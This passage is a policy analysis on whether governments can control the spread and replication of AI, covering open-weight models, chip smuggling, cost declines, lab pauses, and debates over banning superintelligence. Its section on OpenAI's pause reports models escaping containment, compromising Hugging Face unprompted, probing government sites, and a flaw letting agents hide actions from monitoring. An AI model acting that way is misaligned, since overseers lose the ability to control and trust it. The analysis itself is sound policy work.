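In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published an investigation into American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that firms adopt these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

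Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's AI assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or kept a contract with a Chinese developer. Alibaba would therefore have no account to close if it wanted to withdraw Qwen, and Airbnb could keep using its existing copies even if the US government cut off trade with Alibaba.

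The committees compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. A model is harder to trace than network equipment, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. Smalley lists the committees' proposed remedies, which include an inventory of the AI components in each product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Honest contractors would probably comply, but criminals would not file an inventory.

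According to the committees, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Zhipu model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

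People at Airbnb decide which copies to run, so the AI is not reproducing by itself, and the copies are still domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. But thousands of separate buyers are choosing which AI lineages spread, as Müller and colleagues predicted. They choose mainly on price and performance. No authority approved the result or could easily reverse it.

### Leaks of access and hardware

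Closed models also reach people whom their developers would turn away. Customers normally use such a model through an API, which sends their requests to the developer's servers, but resellers illegally sell this access to others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that use AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). According to the agency, attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

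Resold access is easier to stop than use of a downloaded model, because the developer keeps the weights and can close an account once it notices the abuse. Victims of attacks that use an open model have only their own security to protect them. The agency observed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, which supports Buterin's view that better defence can provide much of the protection needed.

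Customers with access to a model can also copy its abilities without having its weights. The House committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest answers from leading American models and replicate their abilities. Even a developer that guards its weights perfectly does not fully control which systems acquire its model's abilities.

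AI hardware also spreads despite government controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The guilty pleas are stronger evidence, since analysts have to infer from trade data where the goods ended up, but they involve chips worth only about a twentieth as much.

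At an assumed $30,000 each, $3 billion buys 100,000 chips, the top of Barnett's range for training a leading model. The buyers probably hold them in many separate lots, which would make them less useful for a single training run. The biggest companies also spend far more, with Anthropic alone spending nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Smuggling on this scale undermines a limit on how many AI copies people can run more than it threatens the biggest companies' lead.

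### Thirteen times cheaper each year

Each smuggled chip also becomes more useful as models improve. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could correctly answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

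Over two years, a 13-fold annual fall compounds to 13², or 169. If the cost of training fell equally fast, a capability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost

$100,000,000 / 169 ≈ $600,000

two years later. Many small companies, and some criminal groups, could afford that.

The 13-fold figure does not establish this, because it measures what a model's answers cost, not what a developer spends to train the model. Answers can become cheaper because competitors undercut a high initial price, which Roodman and Bye suggest as one reason prices fall fastest at first. They can also become cheaper because a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one that it has already paid for. Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year is for the computing power used in training. At constant hardware prices, the $100 million would shrink in two years to between $11 million and $28,000. The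 13-fold rate is also not constant. The price of answers falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The cost of running a model matters at least as much for controlling replication as the cost of training it, because lower running costs make it harder to limit how many copies run at once. Suppose an agent of a given ability costs $100 a day to run. A criminal group that can spend $10,000 a day can run 100 of them. If the running cost falls 13-fold each year, the same budget pays for 16,900 agents after two years. Police would then have to cut the group's spending by more than 99% to bring the number back to 100.

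Defenders' systems are also getting cheaper. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argued that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of ability. Lower prices could keep most ordinary customers with suppliers that an auditor can visit, but they would not attract a customer who wants an unsupervised model.

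### What control over the leading companies achieves

Building the best new model is becoming more expensive, even as matching an old one becomes cheaper. Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter of 2026 was more than twenty times its $433 million bill for all of 2023. Few organisations can spend this much, so a government can negotiate with nearly all the American ones at once. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from President Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. The six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

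The deadlines make a broken promise easy to notice, but the accord behind them is "nonbinding", according to a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers whose models American firms are downloading.

OpenAI's recent pause is better evidence that someone can stop frontier work, because it actually happened. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed without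 internet access. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Containment has failed even on machines that one company owned and monitored, where it should be easiest. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg reports that outside evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but the evaluators had not verified the fix.

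OpenAI also paused voluntarily and could resume whenever it liked. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months and that it expected to need more. Earlier in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, warned that the laboratories might struggle to agree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed in August that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. This disagreement about whether there is a problem will make it hard for rivals to agree on when to pause.

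### How governments have used their power over AI

The US government's dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Proposals for central control usually assume that a state with power over AI developers would use it to restrain them, but in this case the developer sought the restrictions.

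The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one and upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes both rulings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

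The government's position has some democratic appeal because voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and an army has reason to fear a contractor that could change its software during a war. Anthropic's supporters can answer that voters would struggle to remove a government that had automated its army and its surveillance. Decentralists can take the case as a warning about any world controller, because a state used its power over AI to penalise a developer for insisting on limits. An advocate of limits can reply that independent courts reviewed the government's decisions and struck one down. This reply supports national regulation more than global control, since a world authority might face no such courts.

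The Pentagon's reasoning also conflicts with a common safety measure, in which regulators have developers keep some influence over a model after release so that they can correct or withdraw it if it is faulty. A customer that sees this influence as a danger has reason to prefer a model it can run on its own machines, where nobody else can switch it off.

Rivalry between states also encourages the spread of AI. The House committees report that China's government has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". American legislators have responded with a bill to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both governments therefore have a reason to spread models that neither could later recall.

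### How long a lead lasts

Control over the strongest models provides a lead only until others match them. In the House committees' example of cyberattack tools, an open-weight model caught up in about five months. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag by a year or less on several general measures. OpenAI's eleven-day pause would use up about 7% of a five-month lead. If every American company paused for six months and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, that lead would disappear. It might shrink more slowly if those developers depend on harvesting answers from new American models, as the committees allege.

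A few months can still be valuable. OpenAI says defenders now have a brief "defender's window" in which they can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before equally capable attack tools become widely available. Using this window requires control over a few companies for a limited time, which the events of 2026 suggest is achievable, though imperfectly. Permanently controlling all replication would require reaching every computer that holds a capable model, in every country, while the cost of running one keeps falling. Nothing in the events of 2026 suggests that any government can do that. The House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep future models in China, but it would not remove copies already abroad, such as Qwen on Airbnb's servers.

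Temporary control is therefore better suited to sudden dangers, such as a new method of attack, than to value erosion. Defenders can repair a known flaw during a five-month delay, and the repair still protects them afterwards. But delaying the spread of each new model by five months only postpones competition among freely available models, which then favours the same traits unless governments or buyers have changed what it rewards.

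## Where decentralists and advocates of limits disagree

Decentralists and advocates of limits can agree that governments control only part of the AI industry but disagree about whether to seek more control. Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated the reasons for this disagreement in November 2025. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. Ball had helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan.

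### Tegmark and Ball on banning superintelligence

In the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, host Liron Shapira asked whether to ban work on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The motion's wording came from a statement that Tegmark's institute had published in October. The statement described superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast of the debate.

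The motion was about what developers may build, whereas limits on AI reproduction mostly restrict copying. But Tegmark also fears copying. He described robots that do every job better than people and run factories that build more robots, and he called these robots a new species.

He mainly argued that learning from mistakes stops working once a single mistake can be fatal. People invented cars first and added seat belts later, but nobody would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait for a nuclear winter before regulating them. He wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with independent experts who would judge each developer's evidence of safety. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had disabled more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA actually refused to approve it, and most of its roughly 10,000 victims were born in other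 countries, so the case supports his argument for an AI regulator better than he realised.

Ball mainly argued that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. He expected that by about 2030 an AI might have solved the unsolved problems of mathematics and surpassed every lawyer and programmer without threatening anyone. A law broad enough to stop a dangerous system would probably ban this one too. Researchers also have to build at least parts of a system to test whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, and Ball feared it would become a monopoly or a "global governmental cartel".

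Both men made large concessions. Ball accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with a disaster whose damages exceed everything a company owns, and that AI will eventually need safety standards. He said he would not support a law making the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but would not worry about the outcome if there were one. He was more afraid of a licensing body on which unions and other interest groups could block useful models to protect jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and that governments should regulate most technologies by learning from mistakes. He said he would happily start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a new model will not overthrow the US government. By then they were discussing a licence more than a ban, and Ball said in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the motion.

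Tegmark and Ball remained far apart on the probability of disaster. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. He cited a paper he wrote with three students, in which a popular plan for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". According to The Cognitive Revolution, he later said he made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark's estimate is also shaky, since the failure of one plan is weak evidence about the others.

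Shapira concluded that this gap was the main source of their disagreement, and that they would propose similar policies if both moved to between 25% and 40%. But Ball also feared a state in which a small group controls the means of violence, a protected middle class lives on rents, and a large underclass has little power. He thought this very likely, and said that licensing AI would make it substantially more likely. Someone who raised their estimate of an AI takeover to 25% could therefore still oppose control if they thought tyranny was the greater risk.

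Ball's 0.01% estimate also leaves out value erosion, which requires no violence. In an interview recorded two months before the debate (summarised in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, 80000_Hours 2025), he worried that AI systems could become a force like "the market", whose incentives people only partly determine. He thought most people might lose their economic role without any model going rogue. He presumably puts the probability of that kind of outcome far above 0.01%.

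### The dispute over prohibition in 2026

Within a year, politicians in two countries had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban, argued that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. He also argued that inspectors could enforce a ban because so few companies make the necessary hardware. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can photograph them. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with sanctions and export controls.

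Miotti conceded that better algorithms and smaller chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years. He therefore wants to hurry, but a decentralist would expect the treaty to fail. He also argued that the treaty could work because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That precedent involves restraint in using existing weapons, whereas his treaty would have to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

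In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill has the problem Ball predicted. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already do this, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that companies are using now. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Better drafting could fix much of this, and Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself.

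In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, rejected the bill for a different reason. He wants a federal AI agency and would consider a pause of several years, but he opposed the bill's ban because it was permanent and bound only the United States.

Britain had a similar argument. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban and seek an international agreement. The government rejected the bill but took up part of the second request. On 30 November, as the Prime Minister’s Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of major economies that Britain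 will chair in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's proposal would leave many independent developers in business, and most of it resembles the transparency and auditing that Ball and Toner favour. It does not limit copying, so value erosion through ordinary purchases could continue. Burnham acted on advice from AISI, the British institute that built the replication tests. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will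 work on more powerful systems.

The G20 may be unwilling to go further. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles in September. These non-binding American guidelines call for regulating AI sector by sector, without creating new regulators for it. Existing bodies could still carry out the checks Burnham wants, but a treaty with inspectors and sanctions looks unlikely soon.

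### A rule for comparing the risks

Four probabilities capture much of this disagreement:

- *e* is the chance that free selection among AI systems destroys most of what people value;
- *q* is the chance that central control works, meaning that it prevents this;
- *t* is the chance that working control becomes a tyranny;
- *b* is the extra risk that control creates if it fails, for example by driving development into secret laboratories.

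Suppose that tyranny and value erosion are equally bad. Without control, the chance of disaster is *e*. With control, it is

qt + (1 − q)(e + b),

because control either works and risks tyranny, or fails and leaves the original danger plus *b*. Control is therefore better when

q(e − t) > (1 − q)b.

The table uses invented numbers, with *e* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.05 throughout, so the risk without control is always 40%.

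| Chance that control works (*q*) | Chance that it becomes tyranny (*t*) | Risk of disaster with control | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 32.5% | Control |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 37.5% | Control |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 42.5% | No control |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.5% | No control |

People who call control unachievable are arguing that *q* is low, which is enough to defeat the case for control in these examples. People who call control more dangerous than competition are arguing that *t* is high. If *t* is at least as large as *e*, control is the worse choice no matter how likely it is to work, unless a failed attempt would itself reduce the danger. Ball made both arguments. He doubted that countries would cooperate, and Marketing AI Institute quotes him calling a consortium of governments "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

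The rule also puts Shapira's prediction in doubt. If *t* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.05, someone who accepts Tegmark's 90% estimate of the risk from AI should support control if it has a 7% chance of working, while someone who accepts Ball's 0.01% should never support it. Someone who puts the risk at 25% should support control only if it is more likely than not to work, and should never support it if *t* is 0.3 instead. Two people who agree on a 25% risk from AI could therefore disagree about policy because one fears the controllers more.

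Decentralists usually assume that failed control makes matters worse, but it could also lower the risk, which would make *b* negative. Prohibition, for example, failed to end drinking but probably reduced it. If a failed attempt at controlling AI lowered the risk by two percentage points, perhaps by allowing time to develop better defences, control would be the less risky option even in the table's last row, with a risk of 37.2%.

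The objection that control is illiberal concerns harms that the rule leaves out. People would live with licences and inspections whether or not the control worked, and would lose any useful inventions it blocked. In the table's first row, control reduces the risk of disaster by 7.5 percentage points. Someone who would accept that much extra risk to avoid these harms should reject control even in that case.

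In practice *q* and *t* tend to rise together, because the surveillance that catches evaders also helps a tyrant. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the objection that a ban is unachievable. It calls for strict monitoring and enforcement, which makes success more likely but also gives the enforcers more power. Suppose a modest licensing treaty has a 30% chance of working and, if it works, a 5% chance of becoming tyranny, while total surveillance has a 70% chance of working and, if it works, a 35% chance of becoming tyranny. With *e* and *b* as before, the risk of disaster is 33% under the treaty and 38% under surveillance, so the treaty is better even though it is more likely to fail.

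### How fast selection acts

The value of *e* depends partly on how much time people have to notice erosion and respond. Ball argued that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without any runaway process. Tegmark replied that humans had always been there to slow such loops. He compared AI that improves itself without humans to a nuclear explosion, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Ball also told 80,000 Hours that building AI into the physical economy will take decades, because companies replace equipment slowly.

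There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. But the estimate measures ability, and a developer could improve its models' abilities very quickly while still choosing which traits the models keep.

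The speed of selection depends on how often new versions replace old ones and how heavily the market penalises a valued trait. If a lineage with that trait loses 1% per generation relative to its rival and developers release new versions monthly, its share takes almost 42 years to fall from half to 0.7%. If the penalty is 10%, its share falls below 1% in less than four years. Slower releases would delay the decline in both cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others have proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the number of releases fell in proportion, a trait would go through a tenth as many rounds of selection each year.

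Regular audits of the AI agents that businesses use could test both positions. Decentralists would have reason to reconsider if some harmful trait became more common from one release to the next even though developers were training against it, as would advocates of limits if such traits kept declining, especially in markets where customers cannot easily check an agent's work. A few years of data would reveal selection only if it were strong.

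### Whether defenders can keep up

Buterin's d/acc relies on defence being easy enough that nobody needs to control other people's AI. Mindplex goes further and argues that only good superintelligence can protect people from bad superintelligence, as antivirus software protects them from malware. Tegmark would reply that nobody yet knows how to make good superintelligence.

Ball's approach depends on layers of defence. To guard against someone using AI to make a virus, he would have AI companies watch for misuse, DNA suppliers screen their orders, sensors monitor for new diseases and manufacturers produce vaccines quickly. He admitted that each layer has gaps. For instance, if suppliers screen only orders of at least 50 DNA letters, an attacker can order pieces of 49 and join them.

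Suppose each of four layers of defense independently stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. Only one attempt in 625 gets through all four, but if a thousand people try, there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. Such layers work well against attacks that do limited damage, but much less well if a single success could kill millions. They would also be weaker if one AI system could find a way past all of them, since their failures would no longer be independent.

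Burnham pointed to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, whose speed suggested to him that the attackers had used AI. One breach is poor evidence, because the ministry may have had weak security. Following organisations that already use the best AI defences would be more informative. If they kept losing to attackers who had only freely available models, decentralists could no longer rely on defence. If their losses stayed flat for several years while attacks became cheaper, advocates of limits would have less reason to restrict those models. Neither result would be much evidence about value erosion.

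### Which mistake is easier to undo

Tegmark argued that regulation would come too late once a superintelligence had taken over. Ball fears a different permanent mistake. He told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape later choices and become hard to change. His example was open-weight models, which may turn out to be the best protection against a few enormously powerful companies. A rule that suppressed them now could remove that protection before anyone knew they needed it. In the debate, he gave the example of the FDA, which tests drugs for their average effect on large groups. He thinks this approach no longer fits what biologists know about disease, but the people who run expensive clinical trials have an interest in keeping it.

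How long a mistaken ban lasts depends on how easily people can repeal it. A ban with a 5% chance of repeal each year lasts 20 years on average, and one with a 0.5% chance lasts 200. Even the longer ban would do less harm than extinction. But a ban that created a lasting world authority might never end, which would make it as irreversible as extinction.

Some bans do end. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it resumed. If governments passed AI restrictions with fixed expiry dates and let them lapse when the evidence improved, decentralists would have less reason to fear the next restriction. Advocates of limits would have to take Ball's worry more seriously if officials kept renewing the restrictions for new reasons. Decentralists should treat the release of AI as harder to reverse if companies and police repeatedly failed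 to remove an escaped program that was copying itself.

*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from RAND, an American research institute, that tries to avoid both mistakes. Because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain, RAND advises the US government to spend money now on keeping its options open. For example, it proposes developing technology that could verify a future agreement, even if none is ever signed. This would make control more likely to work if governments later chose it. Ball might accept that, since in the interview he supported measures that help in many possible futures, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection. A decentralist could still worry that governments would use monitoring equipment simply because they had it.

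### Whether changed descendants count as a loss

People can agree about what AI will do and still estimate *e* differently. Suppose two people think there is an 80% chance that competition will produce a world run by AI systems with very different values. One thinks it 50% likely that such a world would have lost most of what matters, so her *e* is 0.4. The other agrees with Hanson that strange descendants are still descendants and thinks such a loss only 10% likely, so his *e* is 0.08. If both put *t* at 0.2 and expect a failed attempt to add some risk, she should support control if it seems achievable, while he should reject it however well it works.

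Tegmark agrees with her. He said it would be "incredibly unambitious" for humans to build their own replacements after working for hundreds of thousands of years to take charge of their lives. Ball answered that today's world would have seemed alien to people a century or two ago, and that humans may thrive among machines that surpass them at many tasks. This answer doesn't commit him to accepting a world without humans. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he finds it "very troubling" that nobody has described an attractive and stable society after superintelligence.

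Some evidence would bear on this dispute. If researchers found good reason to think that the most competitive AI systems feel nothing, someone who welcomes them as descendants because their lives would be worth living would have to reconsider, though Carlsmith thinks even locusts might be conscious. If AI systems kept friendship, humour and curiosity through many generations of hard competition, someone who fears an empty economy could worry somewhat less. But someone who wants human beings themselves to continue, or to remain in charge, would not change her mind however happy the machines were.
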